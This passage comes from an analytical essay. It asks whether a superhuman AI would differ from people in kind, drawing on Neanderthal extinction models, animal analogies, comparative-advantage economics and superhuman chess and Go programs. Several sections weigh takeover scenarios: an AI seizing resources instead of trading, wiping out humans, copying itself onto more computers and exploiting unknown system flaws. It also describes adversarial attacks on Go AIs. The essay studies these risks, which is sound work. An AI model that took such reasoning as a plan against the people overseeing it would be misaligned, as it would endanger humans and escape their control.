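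Kolodny and Feldman also modeled Neanderthals migrating to Africa. If Africa had ten times as many bands as Europe, and each Neanderthal band was ten times as likely to migrate as each modern human band, the Neanderthals replaced the modern humans only about 10% of the time. For even odds, each Neanderthal band had to be a hundred times as likely to migrate. They concluded that even if Neanderthals had been somewhat better adapted, modern humans would probably have replaced them eventually.

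This shows that chance and migration could have caused the replacement, but not that they did. The model also assumes the direction of migration. If modern humans left Africa more often because they had better tools or made better plans, their minds or their culture might have mattered. Kolodny and Feldman agreed that the species probably differed in ways that affected survival, but thought that archaeologists had been too quick to infer a mental advantage. Art and complex tools became much more common in Europe around the time of the replacement and afterwards. Contact between the species and the move into new lands may have caused that change, in which case the change can't explain why the Neanderthals disappeared.

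Other researchers reach incompatible conclusions from different models. In *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity might be sufficient*, Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019) found that the Neanderthals might have died out because there were so few of them, even if they had been identical to modern humans in cognitive, social and cultural traits. Small populations suffer from inbreeding and bad luck, and their members may struggle to find mates. Popular Archaeology's *Supercomputer model simulations reveal cause of Neanderthal extinction* describes simulations by climate scientists in which only competition could make the Neanderthals disappear as quickly as they did, between about 43,000 and 38,000 years ago. Processes that work by chance are usually slow, so Kolodny and Feldman's explanation is harder to maintain if the two species overlapped for 5,000 years than for 12,000.

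The Neanderthals may not have lost completely, either. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution*, from 2025, describes how small groups of modern humans could have repeatedly joined Neanderthal communities until few Neanderthal genes were left. Many people alive today have some Neanderthal ancestors.

In all of these models, the losing side can disappear without lacking a faculty, so its disappearance is poor evidence that it lacked one. Chimpanzees lack far more of what people have than Neanderthals did, but they have survived. One reason may be that, for most of their history, chimpanzees competed less with people for land and food than Neanderthals did.

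## Domination, trade and coexistence: disputes over the chimpanzee, gorilla and ant analogies, 2014–2025

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) argues that just as the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas, the fate of people would depend on a machine that surpassed them in general intelligence. Unlike gorillas, people would have the advantage of making the first move, because they build the machine.

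Gorillas have lost control of their future, but the number of mountain gorillas has risen to about a thousand since the 1980s because people chose to protect them. So the analogy is mostly about dependence, since a species in the gorillas' position may do well or badly but has little influence over which.

### Arguments that would also apply to chimpanzees

In 2017 the AI researcher François Chollet argued that no machine could improve its own intelligence explosively. He thought intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing and a culture, and that the cleverest people don't gain power in proportion to their IQ. Yudkowsky answered him in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he had co-founded.

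Yudkowsky applied Chollet's arguments to chimpanzees. Chimpanzees depend on their surroundings too, but that didn't stop people from becoming far more capable than chimpanzees. If the limits of the cleverest people showed what any mind could achieve, then the failure of the cleverest chimpanzees to build rockets would show that nobody could walk on the Moon.

This is a good answer to someone who thinks a greatly superior mind is impossible, but it gives no reason to expect one. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are similarly careful in the online companion to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They concede that progress may run into bottlenecks, and argue only that these needn't lie close to the human level, since biological brains have limits that machines don't.

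Part of Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet undermines the other usual support for the missing-faculty argument, the comparison between ordinary people and great mathematicians. A complex new mental ability would need many genes working together. If it needed ten, each carried by half the population, only one person in 1,024 would have them all, which is too few for natural selection to favour the genes strongly. Yudkowsky inferred that Einstein could not have had a large piece of mental machinery that other people lack. He allowed that parts are sometimes missing, which would cover conditions such as colour blindness.

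Yudkowsky also cited a chess game that Garry Kasparov played in 1999 against thousands of people, who discussed their moves in an online forum led by four chess masters. Kasparov won, and Yudkowsky blamed the defeat on how little information human speech carries from one brain to another. Kasparov presumably had no faculty that all his opponents lacked, so a group's loss to one mind doesn't prove a difference in kind.

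To illustrate a wider gap, Yudkowsky imagined showing someone in 1517 the design of an air conditioner. The machine compresses a gas, which heats it, releases that heat outdoors, then lets the gas expand and cool indoors. People then did not know how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure, so they could not have told from the design that the machine would cool a house. Yudkowsky thought that the gap between people and chimpanzees was similar but much larger. For step 2 of the missing-faculty argument, it also matters that a teacher with a hand pump could have demonstrated the missing law in 1517, whereas no demonstration would explain it to a chimpanzee.

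### Whether the step from apes to people can happen again

The philosopher Magnus Vinding argued in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020) that the most important step from apes to people cannot be repeated. In his view, two abilities now separate people from chimpanzees: language that can express complex concepts, and technology that each generation improves. People went from having neither ability to having both. He argued that a species can acquire physics only once, and that after that even a much cleverer mind can do little more than refine predictions that are already accurate, such as those of the planets' positions. A machine might harvest far more energy than people do, but it would only be extending something they began.

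Vinding pointed out that both steps came long after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, and mainly through culture. He concluded that a better "brain" is unlikely to give a single machine sudden power over the world, though he didn't think this justified complacency about AI.

People could invent language for the first time only once, but there may be other abilities they have yet to acquire at all. Yudkowsky noted in his reply for MIRI that people can't copy a skill from one brain to another, so every child has to start from scratch. A program can copy everything it has learned as easily as any other file. A species that gained this ability would be gaining something it had entirely lacked, as people did when they acquired language.

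One side can also win decisively without having a faculty the other lacks. The Incas and the Spanish who conquered them both had language and technology that improved over generations. Guns, steel and horses gave the Spanish only a difference in degree, though European diseases killed far more people than Spanish weapons did.

Vinding also quoted two writers who thought that people could understand minds far superior to their own. The economist Robin Hanson rejected the idea that future machines will be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. He argued that goldfish don't understand us because they seem unable to understand anything abstract, whereas people have several sciences of mind. Hanson had already written in *Incomprehensible Minds* (1998) that people could use those sciences to imagine a "zoo of possible minds" and work out which ones somebody might want to build.

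The technologist Ramez Naam took the extreme case of a computer built around a star. People can already calculate how much computing the star's energy would allow. They also know that a network of such computers would be slow to agree on anything. If two of the stars were four light years apart, sending a question and receiving the answer would take at least eight years.

### What it is worth to know a rival's limits

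Chimpanzees know nothing comparable about people, so Hanson and Naam identified a real flaw in the analogy. It is less clear that this knowledge would help in a contest. A beginner at chess knows what rules a grandmaster has to follow, how he trained, and that he wants to checkmate her king, but she still loses because she can't predict his next move.

General knowledge is most useful when it reveals a limit that no rival can overcome. Suppose a woman encrypts her files with a random 128-bit key, and a rival can test a billion billion keys a second. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys, so testing them all would take about ten trillion years. She can work this out without knowing how the rival thinks. But her calculation only covers guessing. The rival might find a flaw in the encryption method, or persuade her assistant to read out the key. She might even see the rival's whole plan and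 not realise what it was for, like the person looking at an air conditioner in 1517.

Knowing a rival's limits therefore helps more in choosing a contest, or changing its rules, than in winning a contest the rival has chosen.

### Chimpanzees and leopards

The analogy also relies on a single example. According to *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, which cites no field studies, more intelligent animals don't generally dominate less intelligent ones. Chimpanzees are presumably more intelligent than leopards and lions, but they don't control these predators, which sometimes kill them.

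If this is right, people seem to have crossed a threshold that chimpanzees haven't, and they don't dominate chimpanzees simply because they are cleverer. This is close to step 1 of the missing-faculty argument. But the comparison makes step 5 harder to support. A machine could be much cleverer than people without crossing another threshold, just as chimpanzees are much cleverer than leopards without having crossed the first, and the existence of one threshold is weak evidence of a second.

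People who replied to the essay disagreed about what the threshold was. One suggested weapons that could overcome other animals' natural weapons, and another suggested shelter and stored food. Several thought it was the ability to build up knowledge over generations. One of them quoted the writer David Chapman, who claims that people were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. That goes too far, since people crossed the sea to Australia more than 40,000 years ago. But if our species is 200,000 years old and farming is 12,000 years old, people spent 94% of their history without farms, cities or writing. So a faculty may be necessary for dominance but take a very long time to produce it.

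Another participant argued that a species either accumulates knowledge or it doesn't, so AI could differ from people only in speed. A difference in speed alone might still be overwhelming. Someone else imagined being awake only one day a month while other people lived normally. After 24 days of his own life, two years would have passed, and he expected to be lost long before then.

### What ants could earn

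People more hopeful about AI sometimes suggest that it would trade with us. A common reply is that we don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), of the research group AI Impacts, thought this reply misunderstands why we don't. Ants could do many things that people would pay for, such as cleaning inside pipes, keeping other insects off crops, and looking for leaks inside walls.

She made a rough estimate of what ants would charge to clean the floor of a small cafeteria.

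1. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a million ants eat 2 kilograms, which costs about $3 in sugar. Perhaps they would want $5 to give up foraging.
2. A colony of meat ants takes about three weeks to strip a carcass of 1.5 kilograms, so it moves about 70 grams a day.
3. The crumbs on the floor might weigh about as much as a bread roll, or 50 grams.
4. The ants could therefore clean the floor every day for $5. Light cleaning by a person costs about $35 an hour in the United States, so the same money would buy less than nine minutes.

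Her figures don't fit together well, because a million ants that eat 2 kilograms a day couldn't live on 70 grams. Either only part of the colony was working on the carcass, or the colony was smaller or ate less than she assumed. But any of these would mean the ants need less food for the work than she assumed, which helps her argument.

Grace concluded that we don't trade with ants because we can't tell them what we want or what we would give in return. On her account, bargaining depends on a faculty that ants lack but people have. Because people and AI can talk to each other, the comparison fails on the most important point. She thought that very little shared understanding would be enough. If we could offer to spare ants that left the house, both sides would gain, and the ants would need no advanced concepts to accept.

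Several critics answered that trading with ants would take more than a shared language. To clean a floor, a colony would have to know when the floor was clean enough, and find the bin if somebody had moved it. Grace had partly conceded this, since she suspected that ants couldn't remember a promise for five minutes.

Others pointed out that people communicate fairly well with dogs and horses but mostly own them instead of trading with them. Beekeepers take honey from their bees and replace it with cheap syrup. When an animal doesn't do what people want, people can breed one that does. Communication also makes threats possible. If ants could understand and believe a threat to poison them, a householder could make them leave without paying them anything.

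A stronger party might also refuse to trade because it doesn't trust the weaker one. If one person in a hundred would sabotage an AI's project and the AI hired 100 people at random, it would have a 63% chance of hiring at least one saboteur. A participant in the discussion of *Comparative advantage and AI* thought that people might exterminate mosquitoes even if they could trade with them.

Perhaps more importantly, Grace also conceded that an AI may eventually do everything people can, whereas ants can do things people can't. People would then have less to offer an AI than ants could offer us if we could talk to them. She thought this might happen long after AI became very powerful, which would leave people some useful work in the meantime.

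### How trade can help a side that is worse at everything

Economists answer this last worry by pointing out that a party worse at everything can still have a comparative advantage, as the colour-blind fruit picker had in gathering nuts. In 2024 Yudkowsky explained the principle with two imaginary countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

| Hours of work needed | Freedonia | Sylvania |
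|---|---|---|
| To make 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| To make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| To get 30 of each without trade | 26 | 50 |
| To get 30 of each with trade | 25 | 45 |

Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania does. But in the 36 minutes Freedonia needs for a hot dog, it could make two and a quarter buns. Sylvania needs an hour for a hot dog, in which it could make only one and a half buns, so it gives up fewer buns per hot dog. Sylvania therefore makes 45 hot dogs, while Freedonia makes 15 hot dogs and 60 buns. Sylvania then trades 15 hot dogs for 30 buns, which saves Freedonia one hour of work and Sylvania five, compared with each making the same food alone.

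Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* argues that because people's time and AI's computing power are both limited, some tasks may be worth leaving to people even if AI could do them better. But this depends on computing power staying scarce. Suppose an AI can do an hour of someone's work with $50 of computing power, and the cost halves every year. After four years, nobody would pay that person more than about $3 an hour for the same work.

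A participant in the discussion of *AI Alignment through Comparative Advantage* pointed out a related difference between AI and a country. A man who wants to spend his life calculating prime numbers has limited time, so he gains by letting others grow his food. An AI with the same goal isn't fixed in size and may be able to make more of itself.

### Earning too little to live on

*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* contains a second example, which compares the energy needed to make goods. A woman needs 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video. An AI needs 5 joules to make a hamburger and 20 to make a video. If she makes a video and trades it for two hamburgers, she gets both for the energy she would have needed to make one. The AI gets the video by spending 10 joules on hamburgers instead of 20 on making the video itself.

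Now suppose she makes 100 videos a day, which takes a million joules. If she owns a source of energy, she can refuse any bad offer and make her own hamburgers, so trade can't leave her worse off. If she has to buy her energy from the AI, she can't earn enough to keep working. The AI could make 100 videos with 2,000 joules, so it won't pay her more than that, and she would use at least 500 times as much energy as she earned, not counting food.

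*On comparative advantage and AGI* argues that nothing in economics guarantees a wage above any particular level. In the discussion of *AGI will not make labor worthless*, one participant argued that if AI could replace people using fewer physical resources, people would have a comparative advantage "only in theory". The participant thought it would then make more sense to stop supporting them and use those resources for more AI.

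The number of horses in the United States fell from about 20 million in 1912 to 4.5 million in 1959, according to a reader of *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, who gave no source. It has since risen to about 6.7 million because people enjoy riding horses, though few need them for transport. People might likewise keep paying for human musicians, athletes or companions, as long as those who prefer humans can afford to.

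### Taking what one could buy

*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* also points out that the economist David Ricardo's original example, in which England makes cloth and Portugal makes wine, assumes each country can refuse to trade and be left alone. Neither will therefore accept a deal that makes it worse off. If England conquered Portugal, England's ruler would still have a reason to divide the work efficiently, but the Portuguese would benefit only if the ruler wanted them to.

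Each day, trading with the woman who makes cat videos saves the AI 1,000 joules, but seizing her energy would gain it a million. If the AI would lose only that day's trade by failing, it would gain on average from any attempt with more than one chance in a thousand of success. (*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* suggests one chance in fifty thousand, which ignores the lost trade.) If it would also lose a million joules by failing, its chance of success would have to be slightly more than a half. So her usefulness as a trading partner barely protects her. She is much safer if something, such as the police, her allies or her own ability to fight back, would make the AI lose much more by failing.

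Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to sunlight in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. About one part in two billion of the Sun's light reaches the Earth, so a machine that surrounded the Sun with collectors could leave a gap for us and lose almost no light. He compared asking for that gap to asking Bernard Arnault, who had a fortune of $170 billion, for $77. Being able to afford it easily doesn't give Arnault a reason to pay. Selling him a biscuit for $77 wouldn't work either, because he can buy one for less elsewhere.

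Readers objected that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, so an AI that cared about people even slightly might spare them. Others replied that Arnault chooses which causes to support, and that an AI would spare people only if they were among the causes it chose. The outcome then depends on what the AI wants, which the size of the Solar System doesn't affect.

Matthew Barnett objected that Yudkowsky hadn't shown that taking would require fewer resources than trading. Barnett argued that people would resist, which would make taking harder for the AI. Another participant in the discussion replied that a sufficiently advanced AI could overpower or ignore people using fewer resources than it would need to trade with them. This disagreement is about how strong each side would be, so comparative advantage can't settle it.

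Animals often avoid fights when the likely harm outweighs the prize. A comment on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* describes the hawk-dove game, which the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in 1973 to explain this. Hawks always fight, while doves share with other doves and give way to hawks. Suppose a prize is worth two meals and an injury is as bad as losing ten. When two hawks fight, one wins the prize and the other gets hurt, so on average each loses four meals. A hawk does better than a dove when all the others are doves, but worse when they are all hawks. The two do equally well when one animal in five is a hawk, so neither dies out.

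However, the model assumes that the fighters are evenly matched. When one stag yields to another, both avoid a risk of injury, but a rival that can attack without much risk has less reason to hold back.

### Living beside a superior rival

A weaker species may not need to trade or fight if its niche, or way of living, differs from its rival's. In 1934 the Soviet biologist Georgy Gause described experiments with *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism. When he grew two species together on the same food, one always died out. But the species that lost could live indefinitely with a third, because one fed mainly on bacteria in the water and the other mainly on yeast at the bottom of the tube. According to the principle of competitive exclusion, two species that depend on exactly the same limited resources can't coexist for long.

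The equations that Gilpin and colleagues used for Neanderthals show how different two species' niches must be for the weaker one to survive. The overlap between their needs, b, must be less than M/K, where M is the population the weaker species could reach alone and K is the rival's population. If K were a million times M, b would have to be less than a millionth. A large enough rival can therefore destroy a species it hardly competes with. For example, a machine that enclosed the Sun would kill people even if it took nothing from Earth, though one that mined asteroids might hardly affect them.

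Some species survive even when people try to get rid of them. Rats live on food that people store or throw away, and they have survived centuries of traps and poison. People began using warfarin as a rat poison around 1950, and before the end of the decade some rats could tolerate it. But conservationists declared South Georgia, an island in the South Atlantic, free of rats in 2018, after helicopters scattered poisoned bait over it. Rats on an island have few places to escape to, and no new ones arrive from neighboring land.

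Bacteria show that numbers and time sometimes make up for having no mind. A bacterium that divides every 20 minutes can have a billion descendants in ten hours. Suppose one in 100 million has a mutation that protects it from an antibiotic. The drug kills almost all of them, but about ten survive and multiply. They resist the drug without understanding anything, although chemists had to understand something about bacteria to develop it. Bacteria are therefore a counterexample to step 2 of the missing-faculty argument, at least where a blind search can find the answer.

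The smallpox virus also multiplied quickly, but it could live only in people. Vaccination left it with nobody to infect, and the World Health Organization declared it eradicated in 1980. Many bacteria live safely in human intestines because people benefit from having them there. An AI that needed people to run its power stations would have a similar reason to keep those people alive, until it could run the stations itself.

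People would be easier to eliminate than rats or bacteria because they reproduce slowly, need a lot of food and energy, and would find it hard to hide in large numbers. In these respects they are more like gorillas, which usually give birth about once every four years.

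## Superhuman game programs: what people could learn from them and when they could still win, 2016–2026

People have spent decades competing with machines that surpass them at chess and Go, though nobody has yet competed with a machine that surpasses people at everything. The computer Deep Blue beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat former world champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. Nobody now disputes that the best programs play both games better than people do. Whether this is a difference in kind depends on the four tests of time, numbers, teaching and tools.

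The tools test is easy because anyone who consults a chess engine can play as well as the engine, which is why tournament officials look for hidden phones. The engine has no goals beyond the game, so it counts as a tool rather than another competitor. It is harder to say what people can do at the board without an engine.

### What a rating gap means

Players of both games measure skill with Elo ratings. If a player's rating is D points below her opponent's, her expected score per game is

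1/(1 + 10^(D/400)).

A win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. A player rated 400 points lower than the opponent can expect to score an average of 1/11 of a point per game, or about 9%. For a gap of 700 points, 10^1.75 is about 56, so the weaker player can expect 1/57, or about 1.7%. Over 100 games, that might mean three or four draws and no wins.

Rating gaps add up, so the scale can be used to compare players who would never meet. If one player can expect to score 9% against a second, and the second can expect to score 9% against a third, the first is 800 points behind the third and can expect to score about 1% against them.

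Vinding used this scale to argue that human ability covers a wide range. He put an early beginner at about 300, Magnus Carlsen's highest rating at 2,882 and perfect play at around 3,600. The best human is about 700 points from perfection but nearly 2,600 from a beginner. This contradicts the popular picture in which all people have similar ability and machines could be far above them. Vinding added that computers took more than four decades to get from beating a novice to beating Kasparov, and needed about a million times more computing power.

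His ceiling looks too low, because the best engines have passed 3,600 on the rating lists that computer-chess enthusiasts keep. Those ratings come from games between engines, so they are only roughly comparable with human ones. But his conclusion would hold even if the ceiling were much higher, since perfect play would have to rate above about 5,460 for Carlsen to be closer to the beginner than to perfect play.

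A more serious problem is that chess is easy to draw. The formula gives equal ratings to two players who always draw, even if one understands far more, so understanding could keep improving after ratings reach a ceiling. Draws are rare in Go, and the gap between people and programs is wider. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that no human has had a rating above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, reached 5,185. By the formula, a person rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against it.

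AlphaGo Zero may not have been close to perfect either. In 2017 Ke Jie, then the world's top player, lost 3–0 to an earlier version of AlphaGo and said that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". According to *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*, AlphaGo Zero beat that version 89–11 a few months later. Vinding's claim is therefore reasonable for chess, which he admits is a limited example, but unsafe to extend to other games.

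Ratings record how often a player wins but not how, so they can't show whether players differ in kind. What people managed to learn from the programs is better evidence.

### Human Go after AlphaGo

If the programs understood Go in a way that people could not, people might copy their moves but would gain little in positions the programs had never shown them. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested something close to this in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*. They examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. For each move, the superhuman program KataGo estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the best alternative. A smaller difference meant a better human move.

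The quality of play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory. Excluding the move in each game that first departed from every earlier game, moves improved by about 0.6 percentage points on average. Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so the gain could add up to roughly 18 percentage points against an opponent who had not improved.

Players also left known sequences earlier. Before AlphaGo, the first move outside a known sequence was about 0.6 points worse than other moves. Afterwards, such moves improved by about 1.1 points and were almost as good as other moves.

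Memorising the program's moves can't explain all of this improvement. When Shin and colleagues left out the human moves that matched KataGo's first choice, about 40% of the total, the remaining moves still improved. Players also did better between moves 21 and 50, even though 99% of games differ from every earlier game by move 21. And they responded better immediately after an opponent strayed from the program's preferred line, when a memorised sequence would not have helped.

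The timing alone doesn't prove that the programs caused the improvement, but a study described in *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) provides stronger evidence. Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while players with access did.

Bilalić and colleagues found no comparable jump in chess. Their analysis of more than 11.6 million decisions by elite players showed mostly steady improvement over four decades, with no significant effect so far from the neural-network engines that arrived in the late 2010s. Chess players may already have learned the easier lessons, because they had been studying with very strong engines since the 1990s, while Go players had no superhuman program until 2016.

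### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to four grandmasters

People who study a program's games see its moves, but not necessarily the ideas behind them. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying any human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract some of its ideas and teach them to people.

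1. Before it moves, AlphaZero compares many possible continuations. Schut and colleagues looked for simple patterns of activity in its network that were stronger along the continuation it preferred than along those it rejected. They treated each pattern as a concept.
2. They collected positions that illustrated each concept and used them to train another program that had not learned it. If that program didn't get better at such positions, they dropped the concept.
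3. They also dropped concepts that they could describe as well with patterns from human games as with patterns from AlphaZero's own. This removed 27% of the concepts that were left.

Each of four grandmasters then tried to find the best move in a set of positions, studied AlphaZero's analysis of them, and tried a set of new positions based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The scores are anonymous, but an earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), thanks the four grandmasters: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave.

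| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards, on new positions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one position, AlphaZero moved a bishop to a square where Black would want to chase it away with a pawn, then retreated it. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king. The grandmaster had suggested moving the bishop directly to the second square, which would save a move but not draw the pawn forward. With the pawn advanced, White could in one continuation give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, normally a bad exchange, and still stand better. Without the advance, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster solved none of the four positions for this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

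The study was small, with four grandmasters and about 50 positions in each round. The grandmasters improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and got worse on two. No comparison group studied unrelated positions, so some of the gain may have come from learning to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this but think it is less likely with players who are always looking for unobvious ideas.

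The result still counts against step 2 of the missing-faculty argument for at least some of AlphaZero's concepts. After seeing a few worked examples, people started using ideas that seemed to be absent from human games. The result is much weaker evidence about the rest of AlphaZero's concepts, because Schut and colleagues deliberately used the second step of their selection method to exclude any that another learner could not pick up.

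Learning an idea from AlphaZero does not make a player its equal. Schut and colleagues note that people can learn ideas found with its computing capacity but cannot acquire the capacity itself. A grandmaster who knows that a queen sacrifice might work still has to calculate whether it works in the position at hand. AlphaZero can check far more continuations in the time available, an advantage that looks like a difference in degree.

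### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

People have also beaten superhuman programs without matching their skill. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to defeat the Go program KataGo. It could query KataGo's network to predict its replies, but had no access to the network's inner workings. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. Training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

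The opposing program wins by exploiting a weakness in KataGo rather than by playing Go well. KataGo misjudges the safety of large groups of stones that form a closed loop, and the program steers the game until KataGo loses such a group. Letting KataGo search longer helped only partly, since it still lost 72% of games when it examined ten million positions per move. Human experts learned the method and used it to beat several superhuman programs consistently, without computer help during the game. *Adversarial policies in Go* lists five other top programs with the same weakness.

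The program that beats KataGo loses to amateurs, who have no chance against KataGo in normal play. No set of Elo ratings can describe this circle, because under the Elo formula, if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must usually beat C. KataGo's rating accurately predicts its results against ordinary opponents but is useless for predicting its results against this program. Only a strategy that guaranteed at least the result of perfect play by both sides would be free of such weaknesses, and Go, like chess, is too large for anyone to compute one.

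Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences.

- KataGo's developer had been adding examples of the dangerous positions to its training since December 2022. The retrained program stopped losing to the original attack, but a modified attack won 56% of games against the strongest network of May 2024, even when that network searched very deeply.
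- Tseng and colleagues put another copy of KataGo through nine rounds in which it learned to resist each new attack. It then beat all but the last of the attackers it had faced. A newly trained opponent, which used less than 5% as much computing power as the defended program, won 81% of games when the program searched to a moderate depth.
- They also built a program around a different type of neural network, a vision transformer, and it had the same blind spot.

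The defences made the program harder to beat, especially when it searched deeply. But it learned to handle particular attacks without learning the general idea behind them. The attacks look only slightly different to people, and a novice can learn to answer them all. If either player in these games lacks a faculty, it is the superhuman program. Tseng and colleagues suspect that its training is the cause, because a program that plays only against itself seldom meets a situation that neither side would choose.

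The people who exploited the blind spot beat KataGo, but they could not have matched its results against other opponents. They also needed a program to find the blind spot before they could learn to exploit it.

### How large a head start people need

Strong chess players rarely even draw with a top engine on equal terms, so the engine sometimes starts without one of its pieces. These odds games show how large an advantage offsets the gap in skill. A knight is usually valued at three pawns, a rook at five and a queen at nine.

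An engine that assumes perfect replies is poor at odds games, where it starts at a disadvantage, because every move loses against perfect replies and it has little basis for choosing among them. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports that an older engine, Komodo Dragon, won only three of 21 games against grandmasters after giving up a knight. The developers of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, trained special networks for playing at a disadvantage. The table gives some results against grandmasters.

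| Piece the engine gave up | Grandmaster | Time for each player | Score, grandmaster first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Aleksandr Lenderman | 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds a move | 3–15 |
| Knight | Awonder Liang | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 4½–9½ |
| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura | A few minutes | 2–14 |
| Knight | Joel Benjamin | Full-length games | 4–3, with one game left |
| Rook | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 4½–9½ |
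| Queen, in return for a knight | Jeffery Xiong | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | 20–14 |

Liang's result comes from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025). Benjamin's comes from a post quoted by Blass (2025) in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, and Nakamura's comes from Kaufman in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. Nakamura, one of the world's best players of fast chess, also drew a match of even shorter games in which the engine gave up its queen with nothing in return.

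By the Elo formula, Nakamura's loss with an extra knight corresponds to a gap of about 340 points, and his loss with an extra rook to about 130. Having the rook instead of the knight therefore narrowed the gap by about 200 points. This is a rough estimate from 30 games, and the engine also had better hardware for the second match.

An extra rook is normally enough for any competent player to win. But Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that when Leela started without a rook, nobody beat it with an accuracy below 97%, as measured by another engine, and some people lost with 90–92%. Leela kept the positions so complicated that its opponents eventually overlooked something.

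The most recent results are from March 2026. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive games in which the player gave up a knight for the engine's queen. Grandmasters and international masters played more than 400 games, with three minutes per player and an extra second per move. Only Xiong finished ahead of the engine, and he lost more games than he won on his first day. The runner-up scored 25–32. With this handicap, the engine performed at about 2,580 on the international scale for fast chess. If its full strength is around 3,600, the handicap lowered its rating by about a thousand points. A second challenge, in which the engine starts without either knight, opened on 21 March.

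A program can evidently be good at beating people without being close to perfect play, which is another reason to doubt that perfect play is only 700 points above Carlsen.

A head start can offset a difference in kind as well as one of degree. Even with little time to use his meter, the colour-blind fruit picker could have won the contest for the tree if he had started with 31 ripe fruits in his basket. The effect of time suggests that the difference here is one of degree. Benjamin could no longer lose his match of full-length games, whereas stronger players lost badly at the same odds when they had only a few minutes. In the prize games, the engine's rating fell by more than 100 points with the extra second per move, though its opponents had also gained experience by then.

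### Known rules, equal armies and rematches

Chess and Go have fixed rules that both sides know. A grandmaster may not foresee a queen sacrifice, but she knows every move the queen can legally make. Outside games, a superior rival may use a physical effect or a flaw in a computer system that its opponents don't know exists. People can learn about such things too, as they learned AlphaZero's ideas, but perhaps only after a rival has used them to win.

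Ordinary games also begin with equal forces. In a conflict with an AI, people would start out controlling the power stations and factories, which might be a much bigger advantage than an extra queen. But the odds games suggest that such an advantage shrinks when the opponent can force a fast pace. An AI might also copy itself onto more computers, and a chess engine has no comparable way to add to its forces.

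Finally, players can try again as often as they like. Xiong recovered from a losing first day, and the program that beat KataGo practised against copies of KataGo that never learned from losing. People can similarly test an AI system while they control it. Language models also have uneven abilities, which such tests may expose. People would lose this advantage against a system that kept learning, or in a conflict they could lose only once.

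## Whether current AI has faculties people lack: mathematics and research, 2025–2026

A chess engine only plays chess, and people can spend years looking for its weaknesses. Language models work in almost every field that people write about, and they can do several things that no person can. Step 5 of the missing-faculty argument requires at least one of these abilities to differ in kind from human abilities. Mathematics is the best place to look for one, because in the autumn of 2026 AI solved problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades.

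### Five candidate faculties

Five abilities are the most plausible candidates.

- **Being copied.** A company can start thousands of copies of a trained model, each of which has everything the original learned.
- **Recalling vast amounts of text.** A model has read far more than anyone could in a lifetime. It can quote a long document in front of it exactly, though its memory of what it read in training is patchier.
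- **Following many lines of thought at once.** Thousands of copies can work on different parts of a problem.
- **Editing one's own workings.** A model consists of numbers in a file, so a program can change them or restore yesterday's version.
- **A built-in sense for code.** In the early 2000s Yudkowsky suggested that an AI might perceive the structure of a program directly, as people see shapes without working them out from patches of light.

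The table applies the four tests of step 2 to show whether more time, more people, teaching or tools would let people get the same results without the ability.

| Ability | More time | More people | Teaching | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being copied | No | Partly | Yes, slowly | No |
| Recalling vast amounts of text | No | Partly | No | Mostly |
| Following many lines of thought | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
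| Editing one's own workings | Partly | No | Partly | Not yet |
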